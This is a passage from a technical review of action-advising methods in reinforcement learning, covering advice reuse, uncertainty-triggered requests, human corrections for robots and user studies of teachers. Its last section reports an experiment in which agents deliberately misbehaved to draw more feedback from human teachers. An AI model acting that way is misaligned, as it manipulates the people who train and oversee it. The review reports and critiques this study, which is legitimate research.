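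The threshold of 0.01 came from trial runs on the games themselves, and a designer may not be able to run such trials on a new task. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) sets the threshold automatically. After training the copy, the method takes the stored images for which the copy predicts the teacher's action correctly and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of their uncertainty, so the least uncertain 90% count as familiar. This did about as well as the hand-picked value.

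The agent now also saves its budget for images unfamiliar to the copy, and retrains the copy as new advice comes in. It reuses advice on any familiar step, even if this overrides its own best guess. It does so in half of episodes at first, and this share falls to a tenth between steps 500,000 and 2 million. Reuse rose about tenfold. The next table shows average final scores over three runs of 5 million steps, each with a budget of 25,000 pieces of advice.

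| Game | No advice | Used once, asked early | Used once, asked at random | Reused, first version | Reused, later version | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,066 | 1,131 | 1,171 | 1,128 | 1,184 | 1,556 |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 28.8 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 3.7 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 12 |
| Q*bert | 3,155 | 2,278 | 2,529 | 2,435 | 3,814 | 3,705 |
| Seaquest | 4,496 | 6,538 | 5,033 | 8,054 | 8,614 | 8,178 |

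In Q*bert, the first version and both agents that used advice once did worse than an agent with no advice. İlhan and colleagues don't explain why, and with three runs some of the difference may be chance. Longer reuse reversed the loss. It also raised the copy's accuracy from 79% to 93%, perhaps because following the copy more often keeps the agent in the parts of the game the teacher has learned.

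In Pong, asking for advice at random moments and using each piece once did almost as well as the full method. Much of the benefit there may come from spreading requests over more varied situations, which doesn't require a second network.

These results look more favourable to long-lasting advice than those of Zhu and colleagues, whose Mario agent finished with a lower score when its advice lasted longest. But in the later version, the agent still acts on its own in at least half of episodes. All the teachers were also competent, so none of these experiments shows what happens when a network learns to copy bad advice and applies it to thousands of similar images.

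### Storing advice by group

*Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2023) presents a method closer to the dictionary. Broad-Persistent Advising sorts states into groups and stores each piece of advice under a group. When the teacher gives no advice, the agent finds the group its current state belongs to and may reuse the action stored there. Under probabilistic policy reuse, the probability of doing so starts at 80% and falls by 5% per step.

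The groups come from K-means clustering. The algorithm places k centres among a sample of states, assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Nguyen and colleagues chose k with the elbow method, which picks the number of groups beyond which adding another does little to reduce the distances between states and their centres. From 50,000 sampled states, this gave three groups for cart pole and four for a simulated household robot.

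The robot had to cross a room using 64-by-64-pixel colour images from an overhead camera. It could go straight, turn left or turn right, and it lost 100 points for each collision. Four groups is very coarse for such images, because two overhead views of the same room differ mainly in the few pixels the robot occupies. Nguyen and colleagues plot the groups against readings from the robot's two distance sensors, so they may have clustered those readings instead of the images, but four groups would still be few for a room full of furniture.

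The elbow method also does not account for what the agent should do. It measures how close together the states in a group are, but states in a tight group can still require opposite actions.

The simulated teachers had the same accuracy and availability as those in Bignold and colleagues' mountain car experiments. With the 95% accurate teacher, storing advice raised the average reward in cart pole from 178.9 to 183.65, less than 3%, and the agent learned the task up to 100 episodes sooner. For the robot, the average rose from 451 to 616, or 37%. The teacher gave advice on about 47% of steps with or without storage, so storing advice did not reduce the teacher's work.

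With the 47% accurate teacher, neither agent solved cart pole, and both did worse than an agent without advice. Cart pole has only two actions, so this teacher was slightly worse than a coin toss. Both agents always obeyed new advice, so they made a nearly random move on about a quarter of steps, which was too many to keep the pole balanced.

If new advice replaces the old advice for its group, the cart pole agent, with three groups, remembers at most three instructions at a time. Reuse still helped because a teacher who speaks on nearly half of all steps keeps replacing them, so the stored instruction is often only a few steps old and still applies. Broad-Persistent Advising then works much like Newtonian Action Advice, by briefly continuing a recent instruction. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley,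 2021), an earlier version of the work, comes close to this explanation when it says that with so few groups the agent remembers advice for only a few steps, and that keeping it longer would make reuse less accurate.

The experiments therefore give little evidence that the method could help an agent whose teacher spoke once and left the room.

### Learning which situations call for the same action

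Liang and Cruz still stored advice and reused it less over time, but they replaced the groups with an encoder, a network that turns a situation into a list of numbers, or vector. Before the learner starts, a trained teacher network performs the task while the encoder learns to predict the teacher's action from the last 16 states. They then discard the part that makes the prediction and freeze the rest. Situations in which the teacher acts alike should have similar vectors, even if their raw states look different.

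During training, the agent encodes its last 16 states on every step. If the teacher gives advice, the agent obeys it and stores the action with the current vector. If the teacher is silent, the agent searches its memory in four steps:

1. It compares the current vector with each stored one by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

$$\cos(z_i, z_j) = \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

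2. It keeps the memories above a threshold, which was 0.95 in cart pole, 0.995 in Inverted Pendulum and 0.97 in both versions of Ant. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, so they would count as similar only in cart pole.
3. It takes the five most similar memories and combines their actions. In cart pole they vote, and in the other tasks, where an action is one or more continuous numbers, the agent averages them.
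4. It checks that the five are consistent. In cart pole, at least half must agree. In the other tasks, the average distance between the actions must be below 0.5.

If the combined action passes, the agent follows it with the average reuse probability of the retrieved memories.

The consistency check has no effect in cart pole once the agent has found five memories, because five votes between two actions always give one of them at least three. In the continuous tasks, the check can accept conflicting advice that averages to a poor action. If the advice in one memory is to push left with a force of 0.2 and the advice in another is to push right with the same force, they differ by only 0.4, and their average is not to push at all.

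Over nine runs per task, agents with an encoder learned faster early in training than agents that used K-means groups or used each piece of advice only once. The table shows how often each agent reused advice, on average. LSTM and Mamba are types of network for processing sequences.

| | Cart pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant, velocity hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of K-means groups | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
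| Reuses, K-means groups | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Reuses, LSTM encoder | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Reuses, Mamba encoder | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

An agent can reuse advice often without reusing it well. In Ant, the elbow method produced only two groups, although each action sets the torques of eight joints. With so few groups, almost any situation has a match, so the grouped agent reused advice more often than either encoder agent, but it learned more slowly at first.

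The encoder's advantage did not always last. In Inverted Pendulum, the agent's rewards fell in later episodes, which Liang and Cruz attribute to averaged advice that no longer suited the situation. In Ant, a lower similarity threshold led to more reuse and a better start, but old advice later prevented the agent from settling on a good policy. Krening's and Zhu and colleagues' experiments also showed early gains followed by later losses, so advice still needs to end even with better matching. Liang and Cruz suggest making advice fade faster or combining fewer memories as training goes on.

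Better matching also does not compensate for a less accurate teacher. When Liang and Cruz lowered the teacher's accuracy from 100% to 90% in Ant, the encoder agent was as sensitive to the errors as other advised agents. The encoder finds situations that resemble the current one, but it does not assess whether the advice given there was right.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the encoder learned from the teacher's actions before training began, while the K-means groups used only states. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that part of the early improvement may come from this extra information. They also report that similar vectors went with similar teacher actions (rank correlations between vector similarity and action distance ranged from −0.82 to −0.99). This shows that the encoder learned what it was trained to learn, but not that retrieving stored advice helped.

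A fairer test would include an agent advised by the part of the network the designers discarded. With that part in place, the network was a working copy of the teacher that could recommend an action in any situation, much like the copy in the Atari experiments. If following that copy worked equally well, the memory, the thresholds and the vote would be unnecessary.

The largest early gain came in the version of Ant that hides velocity, where the encoder had the added advantage of receiving the last 16 observations, while the learner's own network received only four. The stored advice could therefore reflect movement that the learner had trouble detecting. This is a benefit of encoding a history, but giving the learner 16 observations might have provided some of it without any advice.

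The method would also demand a lot of a human teacher, who would have to perform the task long enough to train the encoder before giving any advice. An agent could already learn directly from those demonstrations.

### Asking the teacher what matters

A teacher can often say why an action is right, so the agent does not have to work out by itself which states are similar. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* uses software that turns an Atari screen into a list of facts, such as "oxygen is low" or "the player is to the left of a ladder". After each round of training, the agent asks for advice on the state where it is least sure how to act. The teacher recommends an action and can also mark the facts that justify it.

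In Seaquest, a submarine game, one such state contains eight facts about divers, direction and oxygen. The teacher recommends moving up and marks only the low oxygen as relevant. The agent can then reuse the advice whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are. Like Bignold and colleagues' rules, this advice applies under set conditions, but the teacher can start from a situation the agent has met instead of inventing a rule in advance.

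The tests used simplified games without some of the usual threats and allowed three pieces of advice in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. GPT-5 wrote a short list of rules for playing each game well, and the experimenters counted how many the trained agent followed. Marking the relevant facts raised the share of rules followed from 75% to 100% in Kangaroo and from 44% to 75% in Seaquest. Kangaroo had only four rules, so the agent followed just one more than before. The average reward also rose, from 51 to 55 in Kangaroo and from 40 to 110 in Seaquest.

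The approach depends on the list of facts including what the teacher needs. If no fact describes a thrown coconut, the teacher cannot make an exception for one. Using such a list also means deliberately grouping many different screens into one state, which is a form of perceptual aliasing. This is harmless only while the differences between those screens do not affect the right move.

Advice that covers many states can also harm learning, depending on how the agent uses it. The rule to go up on ladders harmed learning in Kangaroo because the experimenters had raised the Q-value of going up on every ladder. The agent began climbing down so that it could climb up again, the same kind of loop that reward bonuses can cause. A dictionary would have limited the inflated value to the states where the teacher had given advice.

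## Simulated experts: setting both the moment and the duration of advice

Many advice methods carefully choose either when to take advice or how long to follow it, and settle the other with a simple rule. Da Silva and colleagues' agent asks for advice only when it is uncertain, but it does not store the answer. Bignold and colleagues' agents store advice and rely on it less over time, but they follow every new piece. The two choices affect each other, because an agent that follows advice for longer has less need to ask again but also gets less practice at acting alone.

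### Asking, reusing or acting alone

Sahir and colleagues combine their uncertainty network with a copy of the teacher like İlhan and colleagues'. This gives the agent three options on every step, which it goes through in order:

1. If its own uncertainty is above the 70th percentile of its recent values, it asks the teacher and obeys. It can do this up to 25,000 times.
2. If it has received no advice and the copy is confident enough, it may take the action the copy predicts.
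3. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

As in İlhan and colleagues' later method, the second option is open in half of episodes at first and in a tenth later on.

Unlike a fixed threshold, a percentile works at any reward scale because it rises and falls with the uncertainty values. But it is only relative, so if uncertainty levels off, about 30% of steps will still exceed the threshold, however low the uncertainty is. At that rate, an agent that has mastered its task would keep asking for advice until the budget ran out, after only about 83,000 of the 5 million training steps. Sahir and colleagues suggest raising the percentile from about 50 to nearly 100 as training goes on.

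The order of the options has another weakness. An agent that did not ask because it was already confident in its own choice can still take the copy's action, since the second option does not depend on that confidence. Sahir and colleagues list this as something to improve.

The table gives average final scores over ten runs. The last column is İlhan and colleagues' later method.

| Game | No advice | Asked early, used once | Asked when agent uncertain, used once | Asked when agent uncertain, reused | Asked when copy uncertain, reused |
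|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,133 | 1,117 | 1,107 | 1,105 | 1,098 |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 32.1 |
| Pong | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| Q*bert | 2,679 | 2,054 | 2,307 | 3,654 | 3,508 |
| Seaquest | 5,748 | 8,132 | 8,080 | 8,000 | 8,569 |

Better timing added little by itself, as agents that asked for advice when uncertain ended with performance close to that of agents that spent the whole budget at the start. Reusing advice clearly helped in Pong and Q\*bert, however the agent chose when to ask. With a competent teacher and this budget, how long advice lasted seems to have mattered more than when the agent asked for it.

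### A bonus for following advice

*Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same three options but changes the trigger, because an agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are unreliable early in training. It trains a separate network to turn each state into a list of features. The agent asks for advice when the current features differ enough from the average of those seen so far, with the threshold again set at the 70th percentile.

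Their printed formula multiplies the current features by the average features, which gives a high number for states similar to the average. An agent that followed it literally would ask about the states it knows best, so the formula is presumably missing a minus sign. The average is also a crude summary of experience. A robot that divides its time equally between two very different rooms could find both unusual, however well it knows them.

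The larger change is a bonus for following advice, which Wei and colleagues add because the game's own rewards may be too weak to teach the agent the expert's behaviour. For reused advice it is

$$\hat r_t = \lambda_t \tanh(d_t/d_m)$$

where d_t is how unusual the state is, d_m is the average of that measure, and λ_t falls in a straight line to zero. In Freeway λ starts at 0.5. An averagely unusual state therefore earns a bonus of about 0.38 at first and 0.19 halfway through the decay.

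This bonus lacks the potential-based form that would leave the best policy unchanged, so it has to end. In the Atari games, λ reaches zero after a million steps. The agent may still train on old bonuses for up to a million steps after that, because Wei and colleagues' pseudocode adds the bonus to the reward before storing the experience in a memory that holds up to a million steps. This appears to contradict their statement that the bonus stops affecting learning once λ reaches zero.

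Over five runs, the method learned much faster than Sahir and colleagues' method in some games. Its area under the learning curve was 0.85 against 0.69 in Freeway, and 0.54 against 0.22 in Q\*bert. The gain was mainly in speed, since the agents' best scores were much closer, at 32.4 against 32.3 in Freeway and 4,096 against 4,025 in Q\*bert. Raising the budget from 5,000 to 25,000 pieces of advice helped considerably, but increases beyond 15,000 in Freeway and 25,000 in Q\*bert made little difference.

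### Committing to an expert

Both methods determine at each step whether the teacher is in control, so the teacher's control may last only one step at a time. This is a poor way to learn a manoeuvre such as a lane change, which makes sense only as a whole. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent hand over control for several steps.

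The agent drives a simulated car across junctions without traffic lights or explicit right-of-way rules. It receives a camera image, a laser scan of its surroundings, and the car's speed and acceleration. It chooses only how hard to accelerate or brake, while a separate controller steers. The expert is the simulator's traffic program, which follows fixed rules and has access to the position of every vehicle, including those the car's sensors cannot detect.

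Advice starts and stops as follows:

1. The agent measures its epistemic uncertainty, from the disagreement between several output heads, and its aleatoric uncertainty, from the spread of the worse outcomes it predicts for its intended action.
2. If either exceeds a set percentile of its own recent values, the agent asks for advice.
3. It then follows the expert for a fixed number of steps, called the commitment.
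4. During the cooldown that follows, it cannot ask again.

When uncertainty is aleatoric, an expert can help by choosing a safer action, such as slowing down before a blind corner, even though advice cannot make the world less random. This expert is a program that can also see hidden vehicles the car cannot predict. The car must later drive without that information, so it cannot fully copy the expert's decisions.

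### Ending a commitment early

A fixed commitment can outlast its usefulness, so Abouelazm and colleagues also tested a rule that ends it sooner. The agent estimates the probability P that its own preferred action is better than the expert's, and takes back control when

$$P > \lambda\rho^{t}$$

where t is the number of steps it has followed the expert, λ is the confidence it needs at the start, and ρ is a number below 1 that lowers this requirement with each step.

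To find P, each head estimates the average return of an action over its worst outcomes. Suppose these estimates average 0.55 for the agent's action and 0.50 for the expert's, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08. The difference is 0.05, and its standard deviation is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. The agent's action is therefore ahead by half a standard deviation, which under a normal distribution gives P ≈ 0.69. The paper does not state λ or ρ, but if both are 0.9, the requirement falls like this:

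| Steps followed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P must exceed | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

If P stays at 0.69, the agent takes over after three steps. If the heads disagreed more, with a combined standard deviation of 0.50, P would be 0.54 and the agent would follow the expert for five steps.

P is always at least one half, because the agent's preferred action is by definition the one with the highest average estimate. The rule therefore measures only how clearly the agent prefers its own choice and cannot show that the expert knows better. With these numbers, it ends every commitment by the sixth step.

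Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues (2019) designed the rule in *AC-Teach* for an agent with several teachers. In one of their tasks, the agent had to visit the four corners of a square in a given order, and each teacher knew the way to only one corner. An agent that kept switching between teachers would hover around the middle. Kurenkov and colleagues made the agent stay with its current choice until another was probably better, and they lowered the probability required for a switch over time so that no teacher kept control for too long.

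### What the driving tests found

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the trained cars, without the expert, at three junctions not used in training. The budget here is a share of training time, and traffic density is the number of vehicles as a share of the maximum. The table gives success rates and their standard deviations for the better of two measures of epistemic uncertainty.

| Commitment / cooldown, in steps | Budget | Early stopping | Success at density 0.75 | Success at density 1.0 |
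|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.07 |
| 1 / 1 | 50% | No | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.53 ± 0.06 |
| 5 / 5 | 50% | No | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.03 |
| 10 / 10 | 50% | No | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.59 ± 0.10 |
| 20 / 10 | 50% | No | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.03 |
| 10 / 20 | 50% | No | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.53 ± 0.08 |
| 5 / 5 | 25% | No | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.09 |
| 5 / 5 | 75% | No | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.04 |
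| 5 / 5 | 50% | Yes | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.08 |
| 5 / 5 | 75% | Yes | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.07 |

Advice lasting one step was no better than no advice, while five steps of advice followed by a five-step cooldown gave the best results. The schedules with equal advice and cooldown lengths (1/1, 5/5 and 10/10) all limit the expert to at most half of the steps while advice is available, so any difference between them probably comes from the length of each stretch of advice rather than the total amount.

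But the differences are small for so few runs. Abouelazm and colleagues trained each agent three times and evaluated each one three times. The gap between 0.67 and 0.74 is only about one and a half standard errors if the spreads mainly reflect differences between training runs. The researchers also picked the best of several schedules after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. There is some reason to prefer five steps to one, but the tests are not enough to establish that five is better than ten or twenty.

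The evidence that too much advice is harmful is stronger. Raising the advice budget from 50% to 75% cut success from 0.74 to 0.64 at the lower density and from 0.61 to 0.47 at the higher one, where the advised car did worse than one with no advice. With the other measure of epistemic uncertainty and a 10/10 schedule, the same change cut success from 0.61 to 0.44 in the densest traffic.

Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance. A likely reason is that an expert who sees every vehicle rarely gets into trouble, so the car gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A larger budget also leaves the car less time to drive alone at the end of training. Early stopping helps separate these explanations because it shortens the commitments without changing when advice ends. It restored success to 0.72 and 0.59, which suggests that the amount of expert control was the main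 problem. However, with the other measure it raised success in dense traffic only from 0.44 to 0.48, and with a 50% budget it brought no benefit.

The method does not assume a perfect expert, but the only expert in these experiments was perfect and had information that a human passenger would lack. The experiments do not show what happens when the car commits for five steps to an expert who is wrong.

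### Why a middling duration can be best

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for an intermediate duration. The agent shows a supervisor the path it is about to take. If the supervisor intervenes, the agent records that the correction is better than its own action in the current state. It assumes the same for each of the next L states on the predicted path, so one correction also covers L future steps that the agent never takes.

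Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the agent's performance and the supervisor's is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

Here ε is the error left after training. δ_dist measures how much the states in the recorded corrections differ from those the agent visits, and it shrinks as L grows because each correction covers more of the path. δ_pref measures how much the repeated correction differs from what the supervisor would do in the later states where it is applied. It grows with L because a correction such as "steer left" stops being good advice after a while.

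In a driving simulator, success rose as L increased from 2 to 4 steps and declined at longer settings. Ten steps lasted one second, so the best duration was 0.4 seconds. Cai and colleagues chose an L of 6 for a task in which a robot arm fits a metal ring over a peg. Krening sets the duration of an instruction by how often a person should have to speak, whereas Cai and colleagues' analysis ties it to how quickly the right action changes. But their analysis assumes that the supervisor is always right, and the agent receives no reward from which it could learn that the supervisor is wrong.

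### Advice that stays in memory

Advice can keep affecting an agent long after the agent stops following it. DQN and similar agents store each experience (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If an agent trains on 32 stored experiences per step, it will use each one about 32 times before overwriting it. One piece of advice can therefore shape the network many times, even without a reuse rule or commitment.

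This kind of persistence is safer than a dictionary of instructions because the agent does not have to repeat the advised action, and the stored reward shows how well the action worked. If the expert's braking caused a collision, each replay counts against braking there. For the same reason, Abouelazm and colleagues do not give expert actions an artificially high reward.

How long the expert's influence lasts depends on how the agent draws its samples. Suppose an expert controls 10,000 of the first 40,000 steps and then leaves. If all experience goes into one large buffer, a quarter of each sample comes from the expert at that point, but only 2.5% after 400,000 steps. Abouelazm and colleagues chose a shared buffer so that the expert's share would shrink in this way. They warn that a separate buffer for the expert can keep its examples in use for too long and tie the agent to the expert's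 behaviour.

### Corrections from people on real robots

The best-known recent system for robots, HIL-SERL, does use a separate buffer. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a robot arm practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. One buffer starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other holds the experience from training. Corrections go into both, and the robot draws half of each training sample from each buffer. Human data therefore makes up at least half of each sample until training ends, even if the person stopped intervening long before.

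The robots still improved on their teachers. They reached 100% success on tasks such as fitting a memory card into a computer, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the share of steps under human control fell to zero. Robots that learned by imitation from similar amounts of human data succeeded about half the time and took 1.8 times as long per attempt. Unlike imitation learning, HIL-SERL uses corrections as experience to learn from and does not require the robot to copy them.

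Luo and colleagues also trained robots without corrections, using 200 demonstrations instead. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to 0% on assembling a car dashboard. It stayed at 100% on flipping an object in a pan, but people can hardly intervene in such a fast movement, so we can learn little about corrections from that task. The comparison shows that live corrections are valuable, but not how much of their value comes from replaying them, because removing the corrections also removed the person who helped the robot recover from mistakes.

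Replaying corrections can also make a robot overvalue its own mistakes. Suppose a robot drops a cable, and a person takes over and finishes the job. The reward for success then spreads back through the person's moves and can raise the estimated value of the robot's earlier mistake, as *ReF-HIL* (2026) notes. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, especially early in training, because doing so makes the value estimates too high.

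*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to human corrections to encourage the robot to explore similar actions. It keeps two sets of value estimates, only one of which includes the bonus. The other set uses task rewards alone and supplies the values of later states, so the bonus cannot spread back to the mistake that prompted the correction. When the two sets were merged, larger bonuses made performance worse.

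The bonus fades without a timer, because corrections make up a shrinking share of the buffer as people intervene less. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that it leaves no lasting bias in the value estimates. But their method also trains the robot to imitate the corrections directly, with a fixed weight of about 0.1, and this imitation does not fade in the same way. That could matter because they found that the fully trained robots chose different actions from the people who had corrected them, and that the robots' value estimates for their own actions were at least as high. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which methods that always imitate whatever is in the buffer can keep pulling a robot towards old behaviour after it has found something better.

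On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10% to 50% higher than competing methods and needed almost 30% less human effort, though one person supervised all of these runs. In simulation, four people trained robots with six methods, and HIL-SERL's approach failed to learn within the steps allowed. Simply keeping corrections in the buffer may therefore be enough given plenty of training time but too slow otherwise.

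*RaC* (2025) compared ending the attempt as soon as the person stopped correcting the robot with letting the robot carry on. Ending the attempt made further data more useful. The suggested reason is that a robot that carries on starts from a situation it reached with the person's help and would not reach alone.

Some newer systems replace most human corrections with automatic ones. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and an 8.6% higher success rate across five tasks. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), people still had to take over, mainly early in training, when the robot's policy was most likely to lead it into unsafe situations. On some tasks, automatic help alone produced no further successes for the robot to learn from.

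## Studies of how people give advice

Bignold and colleagues based the settings of their simulated teachers for the mountain car task on a trial with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. Ten students gave action advice to a Q-learning agent and ten gave it critique.

Each student first had a five-minute introduction that explained the best strategy, which is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. On each step, the student had about half a second to press one of two keys or do nothing. For action advice, the keys meant "left" and "right", and the agent always followed the advice. For critique, they meant that the car's last action was good or bad, and the agent added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1 from it. A session ended when the student got tired of helping or thought the car had learned the task.

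The students who gave action advice were right about 95% of the time and gave it on about 47% of steps, compared with about 48% and 27% for the critics. The gap in accuracy is far too large to be chance, even with ten people per group. The gap in how often the groups responded is less certain (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05, and 0.1146 is also the exact p-value of another of their comparisons.

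The 95% figure also comes from easy conditions, since the students knew the solution and could apply it as a single rule. Bignold and colleagues report that students gave advice on 9.15 steps on average, which would mean that all these percentages are based on fewer than 200 pieces of advice.

### Why critique was no better than guessing

Bignold and colleagues mainly attribute the critics' low accuracy to delay. If a student presses "right" one step late, the advice is usually still correct, because the best action in mountain car rarely changes from one step to the next. A late "bad" is attached to the car's next action, which is often a different one because an untrained car picks its actions more or less at random. The mistakes in action advice fit this explanation, as they were most common in the middle of the map, where the best action changes.

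Delay is probably not the only cause of the critics' 48% accuracy. Suppose the car picks randomly among its three actions, so that a third of its choices are right. A critic who judges perfectly but is always one step late would be right 56% of the time, because most moves are wrong and most labels are criticism (1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3). But every critic in the trial gave more praise than criticism, and praise made up 66% of critique on average. If two thirds of the late labels are praise, accuracy falls to 44%. The measured accuracy lies between these figures, so a preference for praise may have lowered accuracy as much as slow reactions did.

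Bignold and colleagues add that critique may take longer to work out. A student giving action advice can follow a rule and see where the car is heading, whereas a critic has to wait for each action and then assess it. The critics seem to have noticed the problem, since they were less confident in their own accuracy than the students who gave action advice.

### How demanding different kinds of teaching are

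Judging behaviour is not hard in itself. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) compared the mental load of four ways of teaching, meaning how much of the teacher's working memory each takes up. Of the 144 people they recruited online, half taught a simulated spacecraft to land on the moon and half taught a program to caption images.

For the spacecraft, each person tried all of the following:

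- flying it themselves with the keyboard
- giving a recorded flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- choosing the better of two flights
- marking the best part of a flight with a slider

People rated the slider as the most demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use, and it took them the longest. Flying and giving a whole flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down were among the easiest. This supports the view that timing was the critics' problem in mountain car. Rating a whole flight needs no timing, but a person giving step-by-step critique has half a second to judge an action and link the judgement to the right moment.

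Reaction times did not always match these ratings of mental load. Koppol and colleagues also asked people to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, expecting slower reactions when mental load was higher. In the captioning task, people reacted fastest while marking the part of an image that justified a caption, although they rated this activity the most demanding. Koppol and colleagues suggest that this slower activity may have given people more opportunities to respond to the circle.

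Preferences also depended on the task. People most liked giving demonstrations for landing the spacecraft, but preferred giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for captioning images. The study didn't test live action advice, so it can't show how tiring it is to say "go right" every few seconds. Flying the spacecraft was the closest of the four options, and it's encouraging that people rated it as low effort.

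### People use rewards to give instructions

A person who can only send rewards may use them to suggest what the agent should do next. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) reports this finding from a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. A companion paper by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, describes the experiment in detail.

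Eighteen people taught a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. They could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to make the reward about it. The experimenters described these rewards as feedback and told participants that they could not tell Sophie what to do.

Even so, 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it was still empty on the shelf. Sophie had achieved nothing with an empty bowl, so the reward only makes sense as a suggestion to use it. Eight people gave fewer than half of their rewards about objects to the object Sophie had last used.

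Sophie's learning algorithm, ordinary Q-learning, could not interpret these suggestions because it credits a reward to the action just taken. If Sophie had just put down the spoon when a person rewarded the bowl, the algorithm would learn that putting down the spoon was good. The critics in mountain car also had no way to recommend an action, so some of their "wrong" labels may have been meant as instructions, though Bignold and colleagues did not test this.

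Thomaz and Breazeal then modified the robot to accept guidance about its next action as well as feedback. In a second study, the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures. Teachers also use rewards to encourage a learner, and later experiments found that they did this less when they had a separate button for encouragement. An agent can therefore get cleaner critique by giving people another way to express what they would otherwise put into rewards.

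People preferred praise in this game too, where 69.8% of rewards were positive. They did so even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage Sophie, as they would a human learner, or may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

### How much people say, and when

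Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although they had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action. In interviews, people said they gave more rewards once they realised the rewards were helping. Many tried attaching rewards to objects at first, but stopped because it seemed to make no difference, and the algorithm did in fact ignore the object.

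These participants had a reason to keep going, because their pay, from $5 to $10, depended on how well Sophie baked. But there was a similar pattern in mountain car. Students gave advice more often at the extremes of the map, which the car reaches only after it has learned to build momentum. These were often the last places where they gave advice.

If people say more as an agent improves, most of their help arrives after the agent needs it most. Their help can also stop abruptly. In a week-long online experiment with Tetris, every teacher using the standard interface had stopped by the time their agent had placed 2,800 blocks.

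The wording of the instructions can affect how often people give feedback. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, first told people to press a key if a Tetris agent had made a good or bad move. Feedback was very frequent, so in the next experiment they told people to reward or punish the agent only if they felt it necessary, and the frequency fell. A measured availability such as 47% therefore partly reflects the instructions.

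### Whether an agent can get more out of its teacher

Knox and colleagues' agents used TAMER, a method in which the agent learns to predict a person's feedback and normally picks the action it predicts will get the most positive feedback. The agent receives no score from the game, so it learns only from the person.

In their first experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 students that they were teaching the agent and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording, although the agent learned from both groups. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback and produced similarly good agents. On both measures, the data favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one. The researchers had mostly expected the students who knew they were teaching to give less feedback once the agent seemed competent.

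The second experiment tested whether an agent could get more attention by misbehaving. In one group, when the teacher gave feedback less often, the agent began to choose moves it predicted the teacher would like less. A second group taught agents that misbehaved on a schedule copied from someone else's session, and a third taught agents that always played their best.

Across all participants, misbehaviour did not significantly change the amount of feedback, and the agents that misbehaved learned less. Knox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that misbehaviour can increase feedback, based on a second analysis of only the 36 people whose agents had learned to play reasonably well. Their reason for this restriction is sensible, since nobody can notice deliberate mistakes by an agent that always plays badly. But it left only ten people with agents that reacted to them, and the increase was only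 marginally significant, so the evidence for it is weak at most.

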